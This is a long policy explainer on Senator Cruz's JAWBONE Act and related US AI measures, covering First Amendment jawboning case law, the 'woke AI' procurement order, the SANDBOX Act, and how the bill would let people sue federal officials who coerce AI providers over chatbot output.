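# Ted Cruz's proposal to stop federal officials coercing AI developers over what their systems say

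## What jawboning means in law, and how the complaint reached AI

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the US Senate Commerce Committee, wants people to be able to sue federal agencies and officials who coerce AI companies over what their systems say. He proposed this in an AI policy framework in September 2025 and turned it into a bill with Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, in June 2026. The bill, the JAWBONE Act (S. 4749), also covers social media and broadcasting. The committee approved it 18 to 10 on 16 September 2026.

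Jawboning is informal government pressure on a private company to restrict or change speech that the government could not lawfully ban itself. The word once had a wider use. Genevieve Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, recalls that critics accused President John F. Kennedy of jawboning steel companies in the early 1960s, when he threatened them with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to hold down prices. Today it mostly concerns speech and the companies that carry it. The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from abridging freedom of speech, but it does not bind private companies. A social media platform may delete a lawful post, and an AI company may train its chatbot to decline a lawful question. An official who wants the post removed or the answer changed can therefore pressure the company instead of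 banning the speech.

### Persuasion and coercion

Officials may lawfully criticise a company, argue with it and ask it to change its mind. They may not coerce it, which means backing the pressure with a harmful act or an express or implied threat of one.

The line goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to educate the public about obscene books and to recommend prosecutions. The commission sent distributors lists of publications that most of its members thought objectionable for readers under 18. In its notices, it asked for "cooperation", mentioned that local police also had the lists, and reminded distributors of its duty to recommend prosecutions for obscenity. It had no power to ban or fine anyone, but the notices frightened distributors and retailers enough to stop sales of the listed books. The state later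 conceded that several of the listed publications were not obscene. Four publishers sued, and the Court found an unconstitutional "system of informal censorship". Part of the problem was that the commission listed books without notice, a hearing or review by a judge, whereas a criminal prosecution for obscenity ends in a trial.

Sixty-one years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same rule to a regulator with real power. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which oversees insurers and banks. In 2017 she began investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members, and found breaches of state law. According to the NRA, Vullo told executives at Lloyd's of London in February 2018 that the department would be less interested in unrelated infractions if Lloyd's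 stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed. Two months later Vullo sent guidance letters encouraging every firm the department regulated to review its ties with the NRA.

The Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, which it had to take as true at that stage, described a First Amendment violation. A plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, a listener could reasonably take as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts look at the official's authority, the wording of the message and how the company reacted. The NRA's insurance was unlawful, but that did not excuse the coercion Vullo was alleged to have used. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that officials "cannot attempt to coerce private parties" to suppress views they dislike. *The JAWBONE Act* (Calvert, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, quotes that sentence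 and dates it to 2017, but the Court issued the opinion on 30 May 2024.

An older appeals court case gives a clearer example of a written threat. Techdirt's *Wyden And Cruz Team Up On A Bill To Stop Government Jawboning* (2026) describes *Backpage v. Dart*, in which Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to credit card companies telling them to stop serving the website Backpage. Dart claimed to be voicing a personal opinion, but Judge Richard Posner pointed to the official letterhead, the phrase "cease and desist" and a staff memo that had proposed "reminders" of the companies' possible liability for money laundering. By contrast, when the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, forwarded reports of election falsehoods to social media platforms before mid-2022, it typically stated that it would take no action, favourable or unfavourable, based on what the platform did with them.

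Most real cases fall between those two, and lower courts have long disagreed about how strong a threat has to be. One federal appeals court asked whether the pressure was enough to "overwhelm the private party". Lakier reads *Vullo* as rejecting that approach. On this reading, an official breaks the rule by intentionally using a threat or a promised benefit to suppress speech, however small the threat or benefit and whether or not it works. That seems the better reading, because the opinion condemns the attempt itself. But Lakier concedes that the Court never expressly disavowed the narrower rulings, so some judges may keep following them.

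### *Murthy v. Missouri*

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the case that did most to make jawboning a political cause, ended without the U.S. Supreme Court deciding the First Amendment question. Two states and five social media users accused dozens of Biden administration officials of pressuring platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. In 2021 White House staff repeatedly pressed Facebook to remove vaccine misinformation. One official, unhappy with the company's answers, wrote that "we have been considering our options on what to do about it", and White House spokespeople publicly raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and Section 230, the statute that shields platforms from liability for what users post. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) flagged example posts to platforms, and the FBI warned them of foreign influence campaigns and a possible Russian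 leak of hacked material.

A federal judge in Louisiana ordered the agencies to stop, and an appeals court upheld a narrower version of the order. The Supreme Court threw it out 6–3 in June 2024, finding that no plaintiff had standing, the personal stake in a dispute required to sue in federal court.

Because the plaintiffs wanted an injunction, a court order controlling future conduct, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one of them in response to something one of the officials did. Past censorship counted only as evidence of what might happen next. To use it that way, a plaintiff had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted the plaintiff's own posts on that topic.

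Jill Hines, a health activist, came closest to linking a platform's restrictions to federal officials. But Facebook had begun limiting the reach of her pages in October 2020, before the White House was in touch with the company, and by the time she joined the suit in August 2022 the officials were sending few messages about COVID-19. The majority found that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and sometimes told the White House that a post broke none of their rules.

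The majority in *Murthy* did not reach the merits, so it did not settle whether Biden officials had coerced the platforms. It did call many of the Louisiana judge's factual findings clearly erroneous. Only the three dissenters, Justices Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch, took up the First Amendment question, and they sided with the plaintiffs. Techdirt nonetheless takes the ruling as support for its view that Biden officials never crossed the line into coercion, though it allows that a few messages came close. *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024), which the House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority published a few weeks before the decision, alleged that the White House had coerced Facebook, Google and Amazon, and that Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their policies in response by the end of 2021.

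The case went back to Louisiana and ended in a settlement with the Trump administration in March 2026. The consent decree, quoted in the Louisiana Attorney General's Office's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!*, bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from threatening social media companies with punishment unless they remove or demote protected speech. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* explains that officials may still give companies information or call a post false, as long as they make no threat. The attorney general announced the end of "one of the darkest moments in the history of the First Amendment", but the decree is modest. Particle News' *Federal Consent Decree Bars Three Agencies From Coercing Major Platforms* reported that it lasts ten years, admits no wrongdoing, and protects only the individual plaintiffs' accounts and the two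 states' official posts, on five named platforms. It does not bind the White House or the FBI, and it does not apply to chatbots.

### Why the rule is hard to enforce

The First Amendment forbids federal coercion, but a person subjected to it may still have no useful way to challenge it. *The JAWBONE Act*, the Senate Commerce Committee's one-page summary of the bill, first cites the difficulty of proving causation. A plaintiff has to show that the government caused the removal, and companies prefer to claim that they acted on their own. This is accurate for a user whose post disappeared, but not for the company. Lakier points out that an official's threat injures a company whether or not it gives in, and that the company can sue over the threat itself.

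Companies almost never sue the officials who pressure them. A regulator can hold up a merger, open an investigation or order a tax audit, so a lawsuit over somebody else's speech hardly seems worth the risk. Backpage sued Sheriff Dart, but the credit card companies did not, and Lloyd's did not sue Vullo.

The other difficulty is recovering damages. Congress long ago gave people the right to sue state officials for damages for violating their constitutional rights, and the NRA was seeking damages from Vullo, a state official. No statute gives the same right against federal officials who violate the First Amendment, and the Supreme Court has declined to create that right itself. Plaintiffs are left to seek an injunction, which is of little use once the official has left office or the pressure has stopped.

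Justice Amy Coney Barrett remarked in *Murthy* that if the plaintiffs had been seeking compensation, tracing their past injuries to the government "would be the whole ball game". With a right to damages, they would not have had to predict what Facebook might do next. They would still have had to prove that officials caused the earlier restrictions, and on the majority's view of the evidence perhaps one of the seven plaintiffs could have done so. A right to damages also does not guarantee success. An appeals court had held in its first ruling that Vullo had qualified immunity, a defence that protects officials when the law was not clearly established at the time. The encyclopedia article *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* records that the same court dismissed the NRA's suit in 2025, after the NRA had won in the Supreme Court.

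All of this assumes that the victim knows about the pressure. Jawboning happens in emails and phone calls, and a user whose post is removed usually sees only a notice from the platform. Without documents, plaintiffs cannot say who told whom to do what, so judges dismiss many of these suits before the plaintiffs can get any. The NRA could make some of its allegations only because a confidential source had talked. Cruz and Wyden's bill would address these problems with a right to damages even if the pressure failed, and with a log of officials' messages to companies.

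### From social media to AI

AI first entered the complaint as a tool for policing social media. In *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, Representative Harriet Hageman describes a February 2024 report by the House Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government. The subcommittee attacked the National Science Foundation for giving university and non-profit teams multi-million-dollar grants to build AI tools that could find and restrict online speech "at scale", and accused the agency of hiding its role. Such grants are evidence that the government paid researchers, but not that an official threatened a company, and a platform offered such a tool could turn it down.

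Cruz's own early objection to AI regulation was a different one, regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In remarks that July, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he mocked the idea of a new bureaucracy to stop AI from "spreading disinformation, promoting bias" and ending the human race. He accused AI companies of exaggerating the dangers, placing former employees in government to write the rules, and then applauding the result. That charge is hard to reconcile with one of jawboning, which requires a company that would rather have refused. Cruz came closer to the later complaint in a Senate Commerce Committee report on CISA, which warned that the officials who had targeted social media were turning to AI.

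*Censorship's Next Frontier*, a House subcommittee staff report from December 2024, alleged that the Biden administration was trying to control AI models in order to suppress speech. The concern is that if a growing share of people get their information from chatbots, an official who can shape the chatbots' answers does not need to get individual posts removed.

Biden-era policy on what AI systems should and should not produce was largely public, and the main documents differ in legal force. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks as part of its ordinary standards work. The framework lists the control of harmful bias as one characteristic of a trustworthy system. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, which included research on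 avoiding bias and discrimination. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was binding and required developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results to the government. However, such an order uses formal power openly, and companies can challenge it in court. None of these documents sets a penalty for what a chatbot tells its users.

The voluntary commitments come closest to jawboning. The White House asked companies for promises while it was also discussing regulation, and under *Vullo*, courts must consider such requests in light of the authority of the person making them. But authority alone does not amount to a threat, and any evidence of one would have to come from private messages or meetings. The House committee seems to have recognised that this evidence was missing. In March 2025 its chairman, Jim Jordan, wrote to 16 technology companies asking for their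 communications with the Biden administration about AI.

Defenders of these policies use "bias" differently, to mean that a system treats some people worse than others because of its design, its training data or its users' mistakes. The day before the Judiciary report came out, a House task force co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat published a 253-page study of AI (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*). The ACLU, a civil liberties group that had represented the NRA against Vullo, welcomed the study for recognising "serious risks of discrimination and bias", above all in police use of facial recognition. On this view, asking developers to fix bias is no more censorship than asking a carmaker to fix its brakes. The comparison holds well for facial recognition but is weaker for a chatbot, where reducing bias can mean changing what the system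 says about race, sex or politics, and critics may call that change censorship.

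## The September 2025 framework, the SANDBOX Act and "woke AI"

Cruz published his own plan, the "Legislative Framework for American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on 10 September 2025. The R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, a supportive commentary, lists the framework's five pillars: innovation and growth, free speech, an end to the "patchwork" of AI regulation, protection against nefarious uses of AI, and the defence of human value and dignity.

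The SANDBOX Act, which Cruz introduced the same day, was the only part of the plan that came as a bill. It would let companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules. Erwin, in *Senator Cruz Leads on AI*, was enthusiastic about the framework but described the other pillars as "broad principles". Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, found some of the recommendations ambiguous, including a call to "Reinvigorate Bioethical Considerations in Federal Policy". At a hearing that day, Cruz argued for a federal standard that would override state AI laws, an idea the Senate had rejected 99–1 that summer, but he did not explain what the standard would contain, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025).

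### The free-speech pillar

The second pillar had three items, one domestic, one on standards and one foreign. The domestic item appeared under the headings "Anti-Jawboning" and "Stop Government Censorship". Erwin took it to mean that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, should have the same protection from government pressure that Cruz wanted for social media companies. But there was no bill text, so Cruz had yet to define the forbidden pressure or say who could sue over it. AI also raises a harder legal question than social media. Kraus points out that earlier fights over online censorship were almost entirely about human speech, and that how the First Amendment applies to a model's output is largely unexplored. When an official pressures a company to change a chatbot's answer, the speech at stake could be the company's or the user's, though on some views the answer is nobody's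 speech.

The second item, in Erwin's summary, was a demand that NIST include free speech in its standards. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, had already made a more specific proposal, calling for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks. Developers can ignore that framework, so neither the old wording nor the deletions coerce them. Still, if naming misinformation as a risk encouraged companies to filter it, removing the word encourages them to filter less.

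Cruz himself put the most emphasis on foreign censorship. In his opening statement, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz: AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*, he described the pillar as protecting free speech, "particularly countering attempts by foreign governments to censor Americans". He did not mention pressure from American officials in that summary. Erwin's example of the foreign problem is Brazilian judges. The First Amendment does not bind them, and a right to sue US officials would not help, so the remedy has to be diplomacy or trade. In August 2025 President Trump had threatened tariffs and chip export controls against countries that kept their digital taxes and digital services laws. The Action Plan also assigned CAISI, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to research censorship and Communist Party talking points in leading Chinese models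 by testing them.

### The campaign against "woke AI"

"Woke AI" is a political label for AI systems that critics accuse of favouring progressive views over accuracy or neutrality. The best-known example dates from February 2024, when users asked Google's Gemini for pictures of historical figures and got Black Founding Fathers and a female pope. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. It said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for requests where a range made no sense.

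President Trump used the episode to justify an order he signed on 23 July 2025. The White House's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) cites, without naming Gemini, "one major AI model" that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. It also cites a model that refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements, and another that put avoiding misgendering ahead of stopping a nuclear apocalypse. The order attributes these outputs to DEI, which it defines broadly to include both distorting facts about race or sex and the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

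Under the order, agencies may buy only language models whose developers followed two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** the model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** the model must be a nonpartisan tool. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

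Vendors can meet the transparency part of the second principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model). If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke its terms and failed to fix the problem, the vendor pays for removing the system.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal purchasing policy, issued the order's implementing guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by OMB's director, Vought (2025), repeated the two principles but dropped the words "such as DEI" from the second. Agencies had to put the requirements into new contracts and, where practicable, existing ones. They had until 11 March 2026 to give staff a way to report AI answers that broke the principles. The guidance expires after two years unless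 OMB extends it, and it is not binding for national security systems.

A vendor must supply at least an acceptable-use policy, a technical summary of the model, user guides and a channel for complaints. An agency that wants more can ask which outputs the vendor's safety filters block, how the model scored on tests of political bias, and whether the vendor changed it to comply with another government's rules. Vought told agencies to make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so they could end the contract if the vendor refused to correct a violation.

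Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, thought the guidance too weak, because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and puts little scrutiny on existing contracts.

### Buying a chatbot and changing it

The same political movement therefore opposes federal pressure on what AI models produce while using federal purchasing to shape it. At the September hearing, Cruz called the Action Plan "a critical step in the right direction", though the plan contained both a promise to keep government out of AI speech and the purchasing rule.

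The defence of the order is that a buyer may specify what it buys. An agency that wants software to answer taxpayers' questions can require accurate, nonpartisan answers, and a developer that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. The order itself makes this argument, stating that the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private market but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Vought's guidance likewise does not cover the regulation of AI outside the agencies.

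Critics answer that a large buyer's terms can change the product everyone uses. Training a model is expensive, and a developer may find it cheaper to adjust one model for all customers than to maintain a separate federal version. AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government...* (2025) compared the order with China's state-driven approach. Trump's message also extended beyond government systems. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported that at the signing he encouraged "all American companies" to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology".

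The defence fits the order better than the Action Plan. The order sets terms for the model an agency buys, whereas the plan would have the government contract only with developers "who ensure that their systems are objective", which could cover products the government never uses. A vendor can do much to comply without retraining its model, for example by disclosing its instructions to the model or letting an agency add its own. But terms such as "objectivity" and "ideological dogmas" are vague, and the agency that interprets them also controls the payments. A developer worried about losing a contract might make its model more cautious about race or sex for all users, even if no official asked it to.

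Anyone can at least read published contract terms, unlike a private threat. Threatening to cancel a contract unless the company changed its public chatbot would be much closer to jawboning. Erwin credits Trump with reversing Biden-era practice but concedes that the president "will not let the practice die out completely".

### The White House asks for a ban on coercion

On 20 March, eight months after the order, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommended that Congress stop the federal government from "coercing technology providers, including AI providers, to ban, compel, or alter content" when the coercion is "based on partisan or ideological agendas". It also recommended that Congress give Americans "an effective means" to seek redress from the government when agencies try to censor expression on AI platforms or "dictate the information"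 that a platform provides.

The words "compel" and "alter" matter for chatbots because an official who wants a model to give a particular answer is not asking the company to delete anything. But the phrase about agendas makes the proposed ban narrower than the constitutional rule against coercion, which has no exception for officials with nonpartisan motives. It would also invite arguments over whose agenda counts. The "woke AI" order is framed as a defence against ideology, and a future administration could describe its own demands about misinformation in the same way.

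The recommendations are not binding. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, suggests that the speech section may be meant to protect the administration's policies on AI bias from a later president. That is plausible, since executive orders are easy to revoke, but a statute that let people sue over coercion would apply to Trump's officials too.

### How the SANDBOX Act would work

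Cruz's first bill under the framework dealt with regulation, a different kind of federal interference. The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), S. 2750, would set up a federal regulatory sandbox for AI in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). A regulatory sandbox temporarily waives or modifies rules so that companies can test products under supervision. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* traces the idea to a British programme for financial technology in 2016 and notes that Utah opened a sandbox to all industries in 2021.

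A company would apply to OSTP, naming the rules it wanted waived and explaining why the benefits of its product outweighed the foreseeable risks. OSTP would have 14 days to send the application to every agency in charge of one of those rules. Each agency would have 90 days to approve or refuse, and could extend that once by 30 days. If an agency missed the deadline, OSTP would presume the agency had no objection. An agency that refused would have to describe the risk, estimate its likelihood and explain why it could not approve part of the request or a safer version. The company could then appeal to OSTP's director, who could overrule the agency.

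Before using a waiver, the company would have to sign an agreement with OSTP and the agency on how it would reduce the risks. It would have to report any harm to consumers within 72 hours. Each waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for ten years in all. The director would have to grant a renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken the agreement and could not fix the breach.

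OSTP could also propose waivers itself. If an agency refused one, OSTP's director would decide the appeal, in effect ruling on the office's own request. Any company that met the conditions could apply to use the resulting waiver.

OSTP could waive almost any federal regulation or guidance document, including regulations that Congress had ordered an agency to write. Kraus lists some that industry groups want changed, such as transport rules that assume a human operator and 2011 guidance on how banks manage the risks of quantitative models. But OSTP could not waive a federal statute or a state law. Consumers would keep their existing rights to sue for actual damages or a court order, and companies would remain liable for any crime that the waiver did not expressly cover.

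The programme would end after 12 years, but some of its effects could be permanent. Every year OSTP would send Congress a list of rules it thought Congress should repeal or amend. If a committee did not act on a resolution to make those changes within ten legislative days, it would lose control of the resolution. Senators could not filibuster the motion to take it up. Congress already has a fast procedure for overturning recent regulations, but this one would also cover older regulations and allow changes to their wording.

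### Political favours and leverage over developers

Critics objected mainly to the power the bill would give the White House. The Revolving Door Project's *Ted Cruz Attempts to Exempt Big Tech From the Law* warned that it could let the White House "unilaterally exempt AI companies from nearly any federal regulation". The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* called the approach "a form of dispensing political favors" and said it had too little transparency and oversight. A joint letter published by the WGA, the screenwriters' union, argued that no pilot project needs a ten-year exemption.

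OSTP would have to give Congress the name of every company that received a waiver, the rules involved and all the application materials, so the complaint about transparency is overstated. The worry about favours is harder to dismiss. The bill lists the decisions that companies and others could challenge in court as final agency actions, including an agency's decision on an application and the revocation of a waiver. But the list does not clearly include the director's ruling on an appeal, where a political favour would be easiest to grant.

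Cruz replied that a sandbox "is NOT a free pass", because existing consumer protection, contract and negligence law would still apply. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*, a collection of endorsements, Meta welcomed a programme broad enough to help many kinds of business, "not just a select few", and the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, liked that the bill "flips the burden onto regulators". Wide eligibility reduces the scope for favouritism but does not change who decides disputed cases.

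In June 2026 the American Institute of Physics' tracker, *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act*, listed no co-sponsors for the bill and no action since its introduction, although Cruz chairs the committee that has it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published a report against the bill in September 2026, *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*.

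The sandbox idea has also appeared in the CLARITY Act, a separate bill mainly about cryptocurrency markets, as "AI Innovation Labs" for financial services. PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) reported that 78 organisations asked Senate leaders in August to remove the proposal.

S. 2750 contains the deregulatory pillar of Cruz's framework but not the ban on coercing speech. It doesn't forbid officials from raising a chatbot's answers while they consider a waiver. Few federal rules govern those answers directly, but a chatbot's developer may also want to sell AI for banks, hospitals or cars, where a waiver could be worth a lot. An official could hint that the application would go more smoothly if the chatbot treated the president more kindly. The bill's written criteria and near-automatic renewals would limit that leverage, but officials would still have to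 use judgment in the first decision and the appeal. On Lakier's reading of *Vullo*, promising a benefit can also be unconstitutional pressure, but a company that complained would risk its waiver.

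## The JAWBONE Act: what it forbids and how it would be enforced

Cruz began arguing publicly for a bill in late September 2025, a few weeks after he published his framework. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, his staff accused CISA of pressing social media companies to restrict protected speech without any legal authority. They also gave more detail about the alleged threat to AI. Under Biden, NIST had published a guide that listed hateful content and large-scale disinformation among the risks of generative AI, and had started a programme to test models. Cruz's staff claimed that the administration required companies that had signed its voluntary commitments to undergo the tests, and called this the start of "a censorship apparatus for AI". But their account describes guidance, voluntary commitments and tests, and no threat to a company that refused.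 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, dismissed the report in his office's *Warner Responds to Partisan Attack on CISA* (2025) as "a cynical effort to distract" from the Trump administration's own intimidation of broadcasters and platforms.

The staff recommended that Congress make agencies' messages to companies more transparent, let platforms report pressure, and restrict officials from "influencing" how platforms moderate protected speech. The last proposal would have covered persuasion as well as coercion, but the bill that followed is narrower.

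### How the bill became bipartisan

The Senate Commerce Committee held two hearings in October 2025. In a statement for the first, printed in the committee's *Shut Your App* (2026), Cruz complained that the Biden administration had "volun-told" AI developers to let NIST test their products. He promised a bill within weeks and invited Democrats to join him.

At the second hearing, Google and Meta confirmed that Biden officials had pressed them to remove posts about COVID-19, but did not say that this pressure had determined their decisions. In *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), Neil Potts of Meta called the pressure wrong and regretted that the company had not spoken out, but insisted that "it was our decision to take down content". Erickson (2025), in *Written Testimony*, wrote for Google that YouTube had rejected suggestions that did not fit its policies. Testimony like this would hurt the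 case of a user who sued over a deleted post. According to Roll Call's *Tech execs give qualified backing to ‘jawboning’ legislation* (2025), both executives broadly supported a bill with more transparency and a right to sue, depending on the wording.

Democrats at the hearings repeatedly asked about Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcast stations. In September 2025 the comedian Jimmy Kimmel made remarks on his ABC show about the killing of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist. Carr then told a podcaster, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way", and said that either the companies would take action on Kimmel or there would be more work for the FCC. According to *Testimony of Harold Feld* (Feld, 2025), the station owners Nexstar and Sinclair announced within hours that they would drop the show, and ABC then suspended it. Nexstar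 needed the FCC's approval for a planned merger. Disney, which owns ABC, brought Kimmel back after customers cancelled streaming subscriptions in protest.

The threat from Carr, a regulator, was easier to recognise than anything in the Biden-era emails because he publicly named both the speaker and the consequence. Calvert quotes Cruz calling the threat "dangerous as hell" and warning that the tactic would "end up bad for conservatives".

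Another example for civil-liberties groups was ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents. EFF, a digital-rights group that represents the app's creator, Joshua Aaron, says senior officials began threatening in June 2025 to investigate and prosecute him. That October the attorney general demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock from its App Store, and Apple complied.

Cruz and Wyden introduced the JAWBONE Act on 11 June 2026. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*, Cruz cited the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency under Biden, and Wyden cited Trump "threatening cable companies because he doesn't like their late-night shows". Roll Call's *Bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats* (2026) noted that two Republicans, Eric Schmitt and Rand Paul, had already proposed their own bills.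 The Cruz-Wyden bill would let officials ask a platform to censor speech, which Paul's would have prohibited.

### What counts as coercion

The U.S. Senate's *Justice Against Weaponized Bureaucratic Overreach to Networked Expression Act* would make it unlawful for a federal agency, officer or employee to coerce, or try to coerce, a broadcaster, online platform or AI provider in the United States into taking a "content action". The ban covers independent regulators such as the FCC, and it counts contractors, consultants and fellows as employees. It applies only when officials act "under color or pretense of office", so a purely private complaint to a chatbot company would not violate it. It does not cover state officials. The text does not mention the president, whom the Supreme Court has treated since 1982 as immune from damages suits over official acts, so Wyden's own example may be one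 of the hardest to bring to court.

The JAWBONE Act defines "coerce" as taking a "harmful, hostile, or unfavorable action", threatening one, or implying that one is possible. The definition does not mention promises. If officials offered a company an easier SANDBOX Act waiver in return for changing its chatbot, the company would have to argue that the offer implied they would refuse the waiver if it didn't make the change.

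The bill lists eight factors for judging whether an official coerced a company:

- the wording and tone of the message;
- any federal regulatory or enforcement authority over the company;
- any reference to adverse consequences;
- whether the message was private or public;
- any disclaimer that the message lacked legal force;
- any factual statement, without legal force, that could help the company decide;
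- whether the purpose was to help the company comply with existing law;
- whether the message led the company to act against its own policies.

The list is open-ended, and the bill does not assign weights to the factors or specify whether some of them count for or against a finding of coercion. A private message may look more sinister than a public one, for example, but Carr made his threat publicly, on a podcast.

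A plaintiff would not have to prove that the company gave in, because an attempt is enough. The plaintiff would not have to prove the official's private motive either, only that a reasonable person would understand the pressure as meant to bring about a content action.

### Content actions and the training of AI models

For a platform, a content action includes adding, altering or removing information, changing how the platform presents or recommends it, restricting a user, and "altering a policy" on moderation. The shorter list for AI covers adding, altering or removing information that the system generates or provides, and limiting a user's interaction with the system, but has no clause about policies.

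An official might threaten a developer to make it retrain its model to be more balanced, or rewrite its usage rules to forbid certain medical questions. The developer would argue that retraining alters the information the model generates, and that the new rule limits what users can do with the model. The government could reply that Congress included policies in the platform list but left them out of the AI list a few lines later. Courts often treat such an omission as deliberate.

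The developer has the better argument in both cases, since the official wants the model to answer differently. The gap matters more when an official makes a general demand, such as that a company adopt a policy on misinformation, and nobody can yet point to an answer that would change. A chatbot company might avoid the problem by arguing that its website is an "interactive computer service", a broad term the bill borrows from Section 230. If that argument succeeded, the platform list, including the clause on policies, would apply to the company.

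A House bill introduced the same day is more explicit. It names training data, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and operational parameters, according to *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026), from Rep. Harriet Hageman's office. It would also forbid officials to "encourage" changes that filter or distort expression because of its viewpoint, which goes well beyond coercion. Cruz and Wyden could add the list of technical targets to their bill without also forbidding encouragement.

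The Senate bill defines "information" as lawful expression that the First Amendment protects, so threatening a company over fraud or child sexual abuse material would not violate the bill. Its coverage of chatbots, however, depends on the unsettled question of whether a model's output is anyone's speech. The bill's findings refer to AI providers' "right to independent editorial judgement", but a finding does not decide a constitutional question. If courts held that a chatbot's answers were unprotected, most of the ban's AI provisions would have no effect.

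### The three exceptions

The ban would not apply to actions officials take as part of a lawful investigation or the enforcement of federal or state law, provided those actions do not violate the First Amendment. Without that condition, an agency could open an investigation to punish a company for its speech and call it enforcement. The committee later cut state law from this exception, as Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026) reported. The exception also seems not to cover threats alone, because it mentions only "an action", whereas a second exception, for warrants, covers "an action or threat to take action".

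The official-use exception allows directions "directly relating to the official use" of a service by an agency or official. An agency could tell its vendor to change how a chatbot answers the agency's own staff, so the "woke AI" order's contract terms would mostly be allowed. The exception would not cover a demand to change the vendor's public chatbot.

In each case the agency or official would have to prove that the exception applied. A plaintiff would still have to prove the coercion.

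### Suing an agency or official

Any "person aggrieved", including the company and users who post or create content, could sue the agency or the official in federal court. A winner could get compensatory damages, reasonable legal fees and an order correcting the violation, but not punitive damages. For example, a journalist who lost income after a platform closed their account could sue for that income even after the official had left office.

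Alex Berenson and Sean Davis, two witnesses at the first hearing, blamed Biden officials for restrictions on their accounts. The bill probably would not "fix that problem" for them, although Cruz told the committee it would. The text has no clause applying it to past conduct, and courts normally presume that a new liability covers only what happens after a law takes effect.

Allowing suits over failed attempts also helps companies more than users. A company that refuses to change its chatbot may still have paid lawyers to deal with the threat, but a user whose access never changed has lost nothing a court could compensate. The Constitution requires a concrete injury even when Congress creates a right to sue. The Cato Institute credits the bill with easing the standing problem from *Murthy*, but a user would still have to trace an actual loss to the pressure.

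The bill tries to help plaintiffs get evidence. If the government moves to dismiss a case for lack of standing or failure to state a valid claim, the plaintiff can ask the judge for limited discovery, meaning access to the other side's documents and other evidence. The judge may refuse. Otherwise discovery lasts up to 30 days, can be extended once by up to 30 more, and covers only what the plaintiff needs to answer the motion. Cato worries that speculative cases could reach this stage before a court has tested them. Techdirt expects "any crackpot" to try, and points out that the *Murthy* plaintiffs had plenty of discovery and still lost. The judge's discretion and the short deadlines reduce the burden on agencies, though 60 days may also be too short to find evidence of an unrecorded phone call.

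Officials could not claim immunity on the ground that they believed the speech was unprotected. But the bill does not abolish qualified immunity, so an official might still argue that the law on chatbot speech was not clearly established.

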